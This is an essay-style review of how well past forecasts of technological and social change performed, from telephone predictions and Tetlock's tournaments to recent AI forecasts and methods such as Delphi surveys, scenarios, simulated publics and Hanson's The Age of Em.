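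Some of the best-known failed predictions may never have been made. Elon University quotes a report in which a Western Union committee calls Bell's idea "idiotic", but warns that the report may be apocryphal. It also quotes President Rutherford B. Hayes asking in 1876 who would ever want to use a telephone, but Hayes did not become president until March 1877, and the White House got a telephone while he was in office.

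Other forecasts look worse than they were because people quote them without the context. In 1878 William Preece, the chief engineer of the British Post Office, said that America needed telephones more than Britain did, because Britain had plenty of messengers and errand boys. He was wrong in the long run, but his forecast roughly held during his career, because for decades Britain had far fewer telephones per person than the United States.

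Knowing the outcome of an event also makes it seem more predictable. In a 1975 experiment, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and four possible outcomes. He told some of them that one of these had occurred, and asked everyone to estimate the probabilities from the description alone. People rated an outcome as more likely if he had told them it had happened, even when it had not. The same effect makes it easy to think that telephone managers should have seen the value of gossip, or that officials should have trusted Londoners. Titmuss recognised the danger, and wrote that the men who planned for air raids could not have known how light the attack would be.

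In hindsight, good forecasts can also seem too obvious to mention. H. G. Wells made a forecast about suburbs in *Anticipations* (1901) that was far from obvious. He reasoned that the size of a city depends on how far people can travel to work in a reasonable time. A city of walkers could extend about four miles from its centre, and one that used horses seven or eight. Faster travel greatly increases the area a city can cover, because area grows with the square of the radius. A circle with a radius of four miles covers about 50 square miles, while a thirty-mile radius gives about 2,800.

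Wells expected faster trains and motor vehicles to let more people have what they already wanted, a house with a garden and some privacy. He thought that by 2000 a Londoner might be able to live almost anywhere south of Nottingham and east of Exeter, and that the whole area from Washington to Albany would be open to people who worked in New York or Philadelphia. He was broadly right about the spread of cities, though he did not foresee the planning laws that stopped London from growing outwards after the Second World War.

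Wells's forecast about suburbs had the advantages that Ricardo's lacked. It relied on a relationship between speed and distance that new machines would not change, and on a preference already visible in the suburbs of 1901. He did not need to know which machine would succeed. In the same book, published two years before the Wright brothers flew, he thought that a successful aeroplane would probably fly before 1950, and he could not imagine a submarine doing much except suffocating its crew. He predicted suburbs much better than he predicted these machines, which is the reverse of the usual pattern.

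But Wells is also a selected case, because people now cite him for the predictions that came true. He made dozens in *Anticipations*, including that an efficient new class of engineers and scientists would take over from existing governments. Rejeski and Olson point out that later writers confidently expected automation to produce a "leisure society", which has not arrived. Social forecasting can look too easy if judged by Wells's prediction about suburbs, or hopeless if judged by Orton's refusal.

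A fairer test uses a set of forecasts collected before the outcome was known. The Frailest Thing's *What Can We Learn From Past Visions of the Technological Future?* (2018) discusses the historian Jill Lepore's review of one such set, a 1968 book in which experts described the world of 2018. She found that most of the machines they expected now exist, but most have had consequences "wildly different from those anticipated". J. R. Pierce of Bell Labs correctly predicted that people would send pictures and text and control computers from a distance almost as widely as they used the telephone, but said he could not guess what this would do to the world. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, also found that Americans had predicted technological changes more accurately than the effects of those changes. Lepore's comparison avoids choosing forecasts by their results,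 but she still had to judge which consequences counted as wildly different.

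## How accurate forecasts of social change have been

Researchers can avoid the bias towards famous failures by collecting forecasts before anyone knows the outcome. Since the 1980s they have asked experts and others for the probabilities of political and social events, then compared the answers with what happened. Most of these events, such as elections, border changes and shifts in public attitudes, were not responses to a new technology, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well people can forecast such responses.

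### Scores and defaults

The usual measure for yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between forecast and outcome, as in the example of the lender. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and someone who answers 0.5 to every question scores 0.25.

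Forecasters gain nothing by exaggerating or hedging under this rule. If an event has an 80% chance, a forecaster who says so can expect an average score of 0.16. She could expect a worse score, 0.20, if she claimed to be certain or said 60%.

A score means little without a simple default to compare it with. Suppose that 2 out of 100 countries ban a new technology next year. Someone who gives every country a 10% chance of a ban scores 0.026, which looks good beside the 0.25 they would get by answering 50% every time. But someone who assumes that nothing will change gives every country 0% and scores 0.02, which is better still. Forecasters who can't beat a default like this have reached their prediction horizon.

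A good forecasting score depends on calibration, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. It also depends on telling likely cases from unlikely ones. If two of 100 countries went on to ban a technology, a forecaster who had given each country a 2% chance would be perfectly calibrated but would not have helped anyone who needed to know which two.

### Tetlock's political experts

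The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of this kind and published the results in 2005. He collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts, according to *Forecasting tournaments* (2014). As Collins explains in *Expert Political judgment*, each question had three possible outcomes, and the experts divided ten points among them. For example, a government might lose power at the next election, keep its position or strengthen it. The project took almost twenty years because Tetlock had to wait for the outcomes.

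Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that simple rules and statistical models forecast more accurately than the experts, although some other people did worse than the experts. CXO Advisory, an investment research firm, notes in its summary of Tetlock's book that forecasters overestimated the chance of change and underestimated the chance of the status quo continuing, and that experts did this more than people forecasting outside their own field. This may be one reason the rules and models did better.

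In Tetlock's earlier study of expert political forecasts, experts had trouble beating both people from other fields and a default based on how often similar events had happened before. Their accuracy also fell as they looked further ahead. Journalists often describe the study as showing that experts do no better than chimpanzees throwing darts, but Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) say in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* that it did not show this. The main study covered at most five years, so it could not show that longer forecasts were useless.

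### Forecasts over 25 years

Tetlock had also asked a few people for much longer forecasts, which he and his colleagues could not finish scoring until 2022. Thirteen people answered in 1988 and 34 in 1997. They estimated the chance that each of about twenty countries or groups would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance of each of 40 possible secessions and border changes. They spent about a minute on each country.

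The table shows their average Brier scores. The "known rate" default gives every case the same probability, equal to the share of cases in which the event later happened. Nobody could have known this share in advance, so the default is a demanding standard.

| Question and period | No change | Known rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
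| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Experts and non-experts both forecast more accurately than both defaults at 10 and 25 years. On nuclear weapons, experts gave an average 25-year probability of 72% when the country later declared itself a nuclear power and 9% when it did not. Non-experts gave 52% and 13%. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* later scored how well forecasters separated the two kinds of case, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the 25-year nuclear questions, experts scored 0.97 and non-experts 0.89.

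These forecasts concerned what governments would do with a technology that had existed for decades. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that "many states can build the bomb but powerful forces deter them", and named South Asia and North Korea as the places where those forces were weakest. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons the following year, and North Korea did so in 2006. This is fairly good evidence that people can sometimes foresee responses to a technology 25 years ahead.

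However, the scores for nuclear weapons depend on only those three countries. To check how much luck mattered, Tetlock and colleagues rescored the forecasts as if Iran had also become a nuclear power, and the experts kept their advantage. On borders, experts did no better than anyone else, and everyone's accuracy fell about two and a half times faster with longer forecast periods than it did for nuclear weapons. Specialists can learn to read the evidence a country leaves during the years it takes to build a bomb, but a border may move because of a war that nobody has yet planned.

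### Rare events

The 1997 group also estimated the risk that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. The proliferation experts gave it an average chance of 5%, and the others gave it 13%. Nobody used one, so the experts scored better. If someone had, the others would have scored better, with about 0.73 against the experts' 0.85 or so (lower is better).

The Brier score also makes little distinction between a small probability and a tiny one. If an unlikely event happens, someone who gave it 10% scores 0.81 and someone who gave it 1% scores 0.98. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for possible catastrophes. This score is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, so the same two people would score 2.3 and 4.6.

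The problem is more serious for radical transitions because the researchers deliberately chose questions about things that change slowly. They describe these questions as easy ones from "a placid period of history". In such a period, a forecaster can build an excellent record by recognising that things seldom change. That record would be poor evidence of how well she would forecast a transition that disrupts many things at once, when a habit of trusting the status quo could make her forecasts worse.

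### Social scientists in the pandemic

*Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) reports a large test conducted during the Covid-19 pandemic. Researchers gave teams of social scientists 39 months of American data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, support for each main party, political polarization, and racial and gender bias. In May 2020, soon after the pandemic began, 86 teams forecast these measures month by month for the next year. The researchers gave the same data to 802 members of the public.

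The researchers compared the teams' forecasts with three simple models. One used the average of past values. Another used a random walk, in which each value is the last one plus a random step. The third used a straight line through past data. Because the teams were predicting quantities, the researchers measured how far each forecast was from the real figure instead of using Brier scores.

The social scientists beat all three models on only one of the 12 measures, which was how strongly people openly associated careers with men. They were significantly more accurate than the public on four measures, including life satisfaction, and no better on the other eight, including support for each party.

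In November 2020 the researchers ran a second tournament, with 120 teams and six more months of data. This time the social scientists beat all three models on five measures, all of racial or gender bias, but a straight-line projection predicted polarization better than they did. Some of the improvement may have come from seeing how people were reacting to the pandemic. The teams also had a shorter period left to predict, and many of them were new.

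Teams tended to be more accurate if they had published on the subject, included people from several disciplines, relied on past data and used simple models. This suggests that expertise can help, but the best forecasters were hard to identify from one success, because only one of the first tournament's top teams was also among the winners of the second.

The pandemic disrupted daily life, but survey measures such as life satisfaction stayed meaningful, and researchers could ask about them in the same words in 2021 as in 2017. If a transition changed what people wanted from life, they might use the same words to mean something else. A correct forecast of the average answer would then miss much of what had changed.

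### Kahn and Wiener's list for the year 2000

In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) recruited eight judges with scientific and industrial backgrounds to rate these forecasts. The judges used a five-point scale from "Bingo" to "What were they thinking?", according to Muehlhauser (2016) in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*. Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was at least "a good prediction of innovation that has materialized".

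About 45% of the forecasts passed. Albright divided them into nine fields. About 80% of those on computers and communication were correct, but no more than about half were in any of the others, which were:

- infrastructure and transport
- health
- materials
- defence
- aerospace
- biotechnology and agriculture
- the environment
- lifestyle

Hines, a futurist at the University of Houston, later graded the list himself. He judged that 49% of its items had clearly happened by 2000 and another 25% were close. The similar total suggests that Albright's judges were not unusually harsh.

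Kahn and Wiener were much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates, though it is debatable whether they meant that 90–95% of the innovations would arrive. Muehlhauser thinks they did, because they gave odds of up to five to one in favour of innovations on a separate "less likely" list, which implies a probability above 83% for each innovation on the main list.

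If the forecasters gave each of the 100 innovations on their list a 90% chance and 45 happened, their Brier score was 0.45, where lower is better. Someone who said that none would happen would also have scored 0.45, and someone who gave each a 50% chance would have scored 0.25. A reader in 1967 could still have learned a lot from the section on computers, but would have needed to know which section to trust.

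Albright thinks the computing forecasts did well because the cost of the underlying technology was already falling steadily in 1967 while its capabilities rose. Fye (2013) examined a different set of technology forecasts and also found that those about computers and robots were more accurate than the rest, though the data did not show why.

### Whether technical forecasts did better than social ones

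Albright's results can't show whether technology is easier to predict than society's response to it. All the forecasts were supposed to be technical, but many also depended on what people wanted. One of the four best-rated, "pervasive business use of computers", was a forecast about adoption. It succeeded partly because companies had an obvious reason to buy machines that kept getting cheaper.

One of the four worst forecasts was the use of nuclear explosives for mining and excavation. In 1962 American engineers used one to dig a crater nearly 400 metres wide in Nevada, but public concern about fallout helped to end the programme, so the forecast did not fail mainly because it misjudged what the technology could do. Kay (1998), in *The future is not what it used to be*, gives a milder example from the same futurists. He says automated grocery and department stores were technically feasible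 by the 1990s, but shoppers didn't want them. Human hibernation, which appeared twice among the four worst forecasts, was a technical failure.

To compare technical and social forecasts fairly, researchers would have to split each forecast into two questions, such as whether people became able to use nuclear explosives for mining and whether mining companies did so. The same forecasters would need to answer both questions on the same day, for the same deadline. Researchers would then need to compare each set of answers with its own baseline. If half of the technical changes in a sample happen but only 5% of the social ones do, a forecaster who always predicts no change scores 0.50 on technology and 0.05 on society, where lower is better, although she has shown no skill at either.

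Wise's finding that Americans predicted technological changes better than their effects comes closest to such a comparison. But effects are often harder to judge, because they can have many causes and forecasters tend to describe them vaguely, so a low score may partly reflect the wording. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, set out to check at least 400 old forecasts for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* calls the results difficult to learn from, and also says vague wording can make a forecast impossible to judge.

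The evidence therefore suggests only that forecasters have done well where a steady trend or a lasting motive was already visible, whether the question was about machines or people. Predictions about chips and about companies buying computers both had this advantage.

### Most AI forecasts are about capability

There are now many forecasts about AI, but few concern society's response. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, review surveys, prediction markets, and models based on trends in computing power or test scores. They distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is widely used, and when it measurably affects society. Most methods predict when a capability will first exist. They rate trends in computing power as a highly robust signal, but forecasts of AI's economic impact as a weak one, partly because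 economists and AI researchers disagree about how quickly AI will spread.

A forecast that seems to be about social change may be only about technical feasibility. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that could outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Respondents were told to consider whether automation was feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it, although Sarma and colleagues say that the second date also requires economic deployment. The 69-year gap is mainly evidence that the wording of a question can greatly change the answer.

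Nobody can yet score a forecast of when artificial general intelligence will arrive unless its date has passed, but scores on narrower questions suggest that AI capabilities have been hard to predict. In 2022 the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments, whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. On average, the superforecasters put the chance at about 2% and the AI experts at about 9%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

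A few forecasts of how people would respond to AI can also be checked now. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked about 400 people to forecast several measures of AI for 2025. They underestimated how much people would pay for AI. The median respondent expected the combined annual revenue of three leading AI companies to be less than $20 billion, but it reached about $30 billion. Respondents also overestimated public worry about AI, expecting about 2% of Americans to name AI or advancing technology as the country's most important problem, when fewer than 1% did. Two questions over one year can't show a general tendency.

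### The expert panel on AI

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute started the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, to provide a longer record. It regularly surveys more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists and people who work in AI companies or on policy, along with superforecasters and members of the public. The median expert expects that by 2040 AI will have had an effect comparable to a "technology of the century".

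The panel's questions address social change more directly than most AI forecasts do. The median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024. Another forecast was that 15% of adults would use AI for companionship or emotional support every day by 2030. Researchers will be able to check both forecasts, but not for several years.

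One of the panel's long-range questions was whether AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems, by 2040. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or more, and another quarter at about 30% or less. The question may already be settled. In November 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems. They wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). If the panel counts this proof, an expert who said 81% would score 0.04, and one who said 30% would score 0.49. A single event can't show which experts were better calibrated, but the proof came about fourteen years before the deadline, which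 suggests that the more doubtful experts underestimated the pace.

### AI 2027

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, is unusually specific about social reactions. In its account of late 2026, the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, people who can manage teams of AIs earn a great deal, and 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. By mid-2027 in this scenario, 10% of Americans, mostly young people, consider an AI a close friend, and far more Americans disapprove of the leading AI company than approve of it.

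In early 2026 the authors graded their forecasts for 2025. They estimated that the things they could measure, mostly test scores, computing power and company finances, had moved at roughly 65% of the pace in the scenario. These grades hardly test the social forecasts, most of which are for later dates. By the end of 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, had also moved his own estimate for the arrival of artificial general intelligence from about 2027 to about 2030, according to Sarma and colleagues.

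The delay makes the social forecasts harder to score. If few Americans call an AI a close friend in mid-2027, the authors may have misjudged people, or people may not have used the AI the scenario describes. The authors could have avoided this problem by making each predicted reaction conditional on a capability.

The forecast about junior programmers looks accurate so far, but someone could have made it by assuming that an existing trend would continue. Economists at Stanford found that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by almost 20% between late 2022 and July 2025, and much of that fall happened before the scenario appeared.

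### Vinge's symptoms

Vinge's 1993 essay made a much older forecast, which is now easier to judge. It described some signs that people would see as superhuman intelligence approached. Automation would replace higher and higher-level jobs, leaving truly productive work to a smaller and more elite group, and "true technological unemployment" would finally arrive. Ideas would spread ever faster, and even radical ones would quickly become commonplace. People in other creative fields would come to share science fiction writers' difficulty in imagining the future.

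Vinge's forecast about jobs looked doubtful for decades. From the 1990s to the 2010s, computers mainly took over routine work in offices and factories, while the number of professional jobs grew. Since then, AI has begun to do work that requires years of training, including programming and mathematical research, as he expected.

AI may have reduced white-collar employment. Axios's *1m+ missing jobs* (2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the earlier trend implied. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. The report attributes the shortfall to people never being hired and lists AI only as a possible cause. Higher interest rates and heavy recruitment during the pandemic could also explain some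 of it.

Technological unemployment has not occurred. HRD America reported an American unemployment rate of 4.0% for November 2026. According to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), companies attributed 208,000 layoffs to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, while American employers normally lay off or dismiss well over a million people every month.

Vinge's other symptoms are too vague to score confidently. Ideas about superhuman AI have become more common since 1993, but he gave no way to measure the spread of ideas in general. Many artists worry about competing with AI, which can now produce pictures and music in seconds, but that is a different problem from being unable to imagine the future. He was right about the direction of automation and has so far been wrong about its effect on unemployment. His range of dates for superhuman intelligence runs to 2030, so he may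 still be proved right.

More recent forecasters have also expected job losses to show up as unemployment. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Weak hiring fits the prediction about entry-level jobs better than the one about unemployment. When a company needs fewer junior staff, it can often stop recruiting instead of dismissing anyone, and people who don't get an office job may find other work. An economist could have pointed this out in advance without knowing how AI works. But Amodei's forecast runs to 2030, and layoffs could still rise after hiring slows.

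### The mathematicians' protest

How much a forecast reveals about social change depends on the question it answers. LEAP's experts forecast whether AI would solve a famous mathematical problem, but even an accurate forecast would not have predicted how mathematicians would feel about it. In September 2026, Terence Tao and other winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The 25 signatories accepted that AI could solve major problems, but said that companies were harming mathematics by treating those problems as a benchmark. They saw solving a problem as only a proxy for understanding it.

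Someone in 2024 could have guessed that a profession would object when machines took over its most admired work, since screenwriters had gone on strike over AI the year before. It was harder to foresee that mathematicians' complaint would be about the difference between solving a problem and understanding it. They had rarely needed to separate the two, because until recently a person usually had to understand a problem in order to solve it.

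A forecasting tournament can include a question about a kind of social change only after somebody has thought of it. The organisers also need a clear rule for deciding the answer, so they tend to choose things that someone already counts, such as jobs, votes and prices. Forecasters could therefore do very well in such tournaments and still miss changes that people who lived through them would consider among the most important.

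### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now make forecasts too, and they have improved quickly. From July to October 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 competed with 843 people in a tournament on the forecasting platform Metaculus. The questions covered big technology companies, American politics, disease outbreaks and the war in Ukraine. GPT-4's forecasts were significantly less accurate than the human crowd's median forecast, and no better than giving every question a 50% chance.

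Two years later the gap was much smaller. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which asks people and AI models about future events so that the models can't have learned the answers in training. In October 2025, superforecasters had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081, and the best model, GPT-4.5, had a score of 0.101. The institute extended the trend and expected models to match superforecasters around November 2026, though it thought this could happen any time from the end of 2025 to the start of 2028. Systems built specially for forecasting were already competitive with good human forecasters. One, made by the British company Mantic, came eighth out of more than 500 entrants in a Metaculus tournament in the summer of 2025.

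These tests mostly involve events within the next few weeks or months, such as an election or a change in a price or published statistic. A model can gain an advantage over a person by reading more news and applying past rates consistently. It is uncertain how much that would help in forecasting a social response with no close precedent, for which people also have little evidence.

AI may make it possible to test forecasting across past transitions. Researchers could train a model only on text written before 1895, ask it how cities would respond to motor carriages, and compare its probabilities with what happened. An ordinary model would not be suitable because its training data describes the effects of the car. Researchers could repeat the test for railways, electricity and the contraceptive pill. The model would need to reason well despite being trained on much less text, and researchers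 would also have to ask about changes that did not happen, because asking only about those that did would give away the answers.

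## Methods for forecasting and planning across a transition

Anyone forecasting life after a transition has to assume that something will stay the same, such as a motive, a trend or the way prices respond to competition. The main forecasting methods differ in what they assume will stay the same. Other methods help people choose a policy without first settling on a best forecast, though they also need assumptions.

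### Delphi surveys

At the RAND Corporation in the early 1950s, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer wanted to combine experts' opinions without letting the most senior or talkative person decide the result. They developed the Delphi survey, in which an organiser questions each expert separately, then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and the reasons for them. The experts can revise their answers after reading it. The organiser repeats this until the answers stop changing much, and usually reports the median as the forecast.

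In an early test of the Delphi method, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and their last from 167 to 360, but nobody found out whether the later answers were more accurate. A 1999 review by Gene Rowe and George Wright found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple average of separate opinions in 12 of 16 studies, but researchers can make such comparisons only on questions whose answers they can check.

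A Delphi survey relies on experts' current knowledge still being relevant after the transition. Anonymity doesn't help if the experts all share the same mistaken idea. A panel of telephone managers in 1890 would probably have agreed, round after round, that the telephone was for short business messages.

### Scenarios at RAND and Shell

Herman Kahn, who later co-wrote the list of innovations for the year 2000, used scenarios at RAND in the 1950s to think about nuclear war. A scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, not necessarily the most likely one. Kahn would start with a crisis, ask what each government would do next, and continue until someone faced a decision that nobody had planned for. For example, if the Soviet Union attacked American bomber bases but spared the cities, a president might want some response other than destroying Moscow. The method assumed that leaders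 would still pursue recognisable interests after a nuclear attack.

Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Shell, added a step to scenario planning in the early 1970s. Before writing any stories, his team separated what was already bound to happen from what was uncertain. He compared the first kind to floods on the lower Ganges, which anyone can predict a few days ahead after seeing heavy rain upriver. The team then wrote a few stories about the uncertain parts and asked managers how their plans would fare in each.

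In 1972 demand for oil was rising, and some exporting governments already earned more than they could usefully spend, so they had reason to leave oil in the ground. Some of the Shell team's scenarios therefore included a sharp price rise. In October 1973 Arab producers cut their output, and the price roughly quadrupled within months. Wack relied on a motive the exporters already had, so he didn't need to know what event would trigger the shortage. But he later estimated that no more than a third of Shell's main decision-making centres had acted on the scenarios. People also tell this story because it turned out well, and it concerned a change in price rather than a new way of life.

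### Conditional forecasts

A conditional forecast has the form "if X, then Y". The forecaster defines X precisely, sets a date, and estimates the chance of Y both with and without X. Sarma and colleagues point out that this is useful for decisions, because an official who learns only that an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a particular policy would change that chance. They recommend asking how different investment or diplomatic policies would affect the development of AI.

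Conditional forecasting, which estimates Y if X happens, assumes that the link between X and Y will survive the transition. It can also mislead when X is a decision. Suppose forecasters expect unemployment of 9% if Congress passes an emergency jobs law and 5% if it doesn't. They may still think the law would reduce unemployment, but expect Congress to pass it only if many people have already lost their jobs. To learn what the law would do, an official has to ask forecasters to compare two cases that are alike until the vote.

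Conditional forecasts are also harder to score, because nobody can check a forecast whose condition is never met. If forecasters predict the effects of five policies and the government adopts one, the other four forecasts remain untested.

### Analogies and role-play

To forecast by analogy, people look for a past case that resembles the new one and expect a similar outcome. In a structured version that Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong tested in 2007, experts listed similar past cases, rated how similar each was to the new case, and matched each one's outcome to a possible outcome of the new case. The organiser then used the outcome matched to the most similar case as the forecast. For eight real conflicts, this method was right 46% of the time, compared with 32% for experts using their own judgement and 28% for chance.

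An analogy works only if whatever produced the earlier outcome is also present in the new case. Donor insemination was a good guide to how people would receive IVF, since both gave couples children they wanted, but it would have been a poor guide to how they would receive genetically modified food. In *Better anticipating unintended consequences*, Andrews advises comparing several analogies, partly because someone arguing for a policy may choose the one that supports it.

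Andrews also describes research that helps explain why a new technology may spread more slowly than a comparison with the old one suggests. People develop skills in using a technology and attach meanings to it, and they have to rebuild both when they replace it. A driver who switches to an electric car has to learn to manage its range, and someone who took pride in a pickup truck's big engine has to find something else to take pride in.

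In a role-played exercise, participants receive a description of a conflict and a part to play, then play out the conflict until they reach a decision. The organiser runs the exercise with several groups and counts how often each outcome occurs. In a 2002 study of six conflicts, Green found that role-playing predicted the real decision 64% of the time, compared with 37% for game theorists and 28% for people who only read the descriptions. Role-playing probably helped because each side had to respond to the other's moves, which are hard for one person to imagine.

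American officials held a well-known role-playing exercise, Sigma II, in September 1964. The team playing North Vietnam responded to bombing by sending more troops south. Despite this forecast, the United States began bombing the following year, and the real North Vietnam responded in much the same way. More recently, AI 2027 drew on about 25 exercises for its scenario. Role-playing assumes that the players have roughly the same motives as the people they represent. It is less suitable for forecasting what happens after a transition, because some of the parties may not exist yet and the organiser has to invent them.

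### Simulated publics

Researchers can also replace human role-players with a language model. They describe a person to the model, ask it to answer a question as that person would, and repeat this with many descriptions to simulate a public. A government could use this method to see how voters might react to a law not yet proposed. This assumes that people's backgrounds will still shape their opinions much as they did in the text the model learned from.

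One early result suggested that the method could work for new events. *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies* (2026) describes a 2024 study of GPT-3, which was trained on text written up to October 2019. The model reproduced the differences between Democrats and Republicans over Covid-19 policy in 84% of cases, although its training text contained nothing about the disease. The pandemic was new, but they had been arguing about the power of government for decades.

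Models are much worse at predicting individuals. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave a model each person's answers to more than 500 questions to create a "digital twin", then asked the person and the twin the same new questions. In 19 studies covering 164 outcomes, the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the real ones averaged only 0.20, where 1 would be a perfect match. The twins' accuracy was 75%, but random answers scored 63%, and a model given only basic facts such as age, sex and income did as well as the full twins. The twins' average answer to a question was about as reliable as the average of ten real people's answers.

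Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, built simulated versions of Dutch survey respondents from answers given before 2023 and compared their answers with those the same people gave in 2023 and 2024. On the survey's regular questions, the best versions matched 54% of individual answers, compared with 48% for a model that knew nothing about the respondents. They came considerably closer to matching the overall spread of answers. They were least accurate for unusual respondents and for questions that divided people. This is a serious weakness for studying a transition, because the first people to respond in a new way are by definition unusual.

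More powerful models may help with some tasks more than others. Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026), in *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, found that models trained with more computing power were better at simulating opinions and behaviour. The models' forecasts of how Americans in a long-running survey would answer in 2019, based on their answers since 1986, improved more slowly. Larger models were no better at reproducing some human tendencies, such as the dislike of risk.

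The best recent results come from asking models directly for a forecast. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of economics studies, nearly all of them randomised trials, and compared their predictions with results released after the models' training data ended. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, predicted 862 effects from 21 papers. Its median error was very small, at 0.053 standard deviations, and its average squared error was about half that of always predicting no effect. The models were also fairly good at identifying which results were hard to predict.

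These studies usually changed one thing, such as a payment or a training course, while the rest of society stayed the same, whereas a transition changes many things at once. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) cites the view that the most fundamental problem for simulated publics is predicting responses in situations unlike those in the training data. Society after a transition is an extreme case of such a situation.

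### The Age of Em

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) is the fullest attempt to apply standard social science to a society after a transition. Hanson assumes that engineers will learn to scan a human brain and run a working copy of it, which he calls an em (short for emulation), on a computer. He then applies textbook economics, physics and sociology to many parts of the ems' lives, from their marriages to the cooling pipes that fill about half of their cities. Where theory doesn't settle a question, he picks the most likely or simplest assumption, and he usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation.

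His best-known conclusion is that wages would fall to near subsistence. He had already set out the reasoning in 1994, in *If Uploads Come First*, using the example of a contract lawyer. With some invented figures, it runs as follows:

1. The lawyer is an em who earns $100,000 a year, and the computer that runs her costs $2,000 a year.
2. A copy of her would already know contract law, so it could borrow the money for its own computer and repay the loan from its wages.
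3. She agrees to a copy whenever she thinks its life would be worth living. Suppose that this takes an income of $5,000 a year.
4. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers, so the wage falls. She keeps agreeing to copies until it reaches about $5,000.
5. Other lawyers may refuse to be copied, but her copies can fill the whole market without them.

If another capable lawyer would accept $4,000, the wage falls further. Training adds little, because a $1 million course costs only $100 per copy when 10,000 copies share it. Hanson told Gizmodo that the wage for each job would fall to the cost of the hardware, plus a share of the training, plus whatever extra it took to get two productive ems to compete. In the book, he expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware, power and cooling. He does not think ems would go hungry or feel pain, and he expects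 humans who own property to become rich.

Malthus's similar forecast failed in industrial countries because people had fewer children as they became richer. Hanson's argument is less vulnerable to this, since it holds even if nearly everyone refuses to be copied. But it depends on governments allowing the copying. Hanson accepts that minimum wage laws could keep pay higher, and that strong global regulation of copying could prevent the fall in wages. He thinks such regulation would require surveillance that is hard to manage, but that is a political forecast, which supply and demand alone can't support.

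The economist Bryan Caplan made several other criticisms in a series of posts for Econlib (2016). He expects employers to copy the most robot-like people they can find, so he thinks it is silly to infer ems' religion or love lives from those of typical humans. Hanson also expects selection, but a milder form. He predicts that most ems will be hard-working, married and religious because such people are more productive today. Caplan also complains that only about 2% of the book is about biological humans, the people most readers would want to know about.

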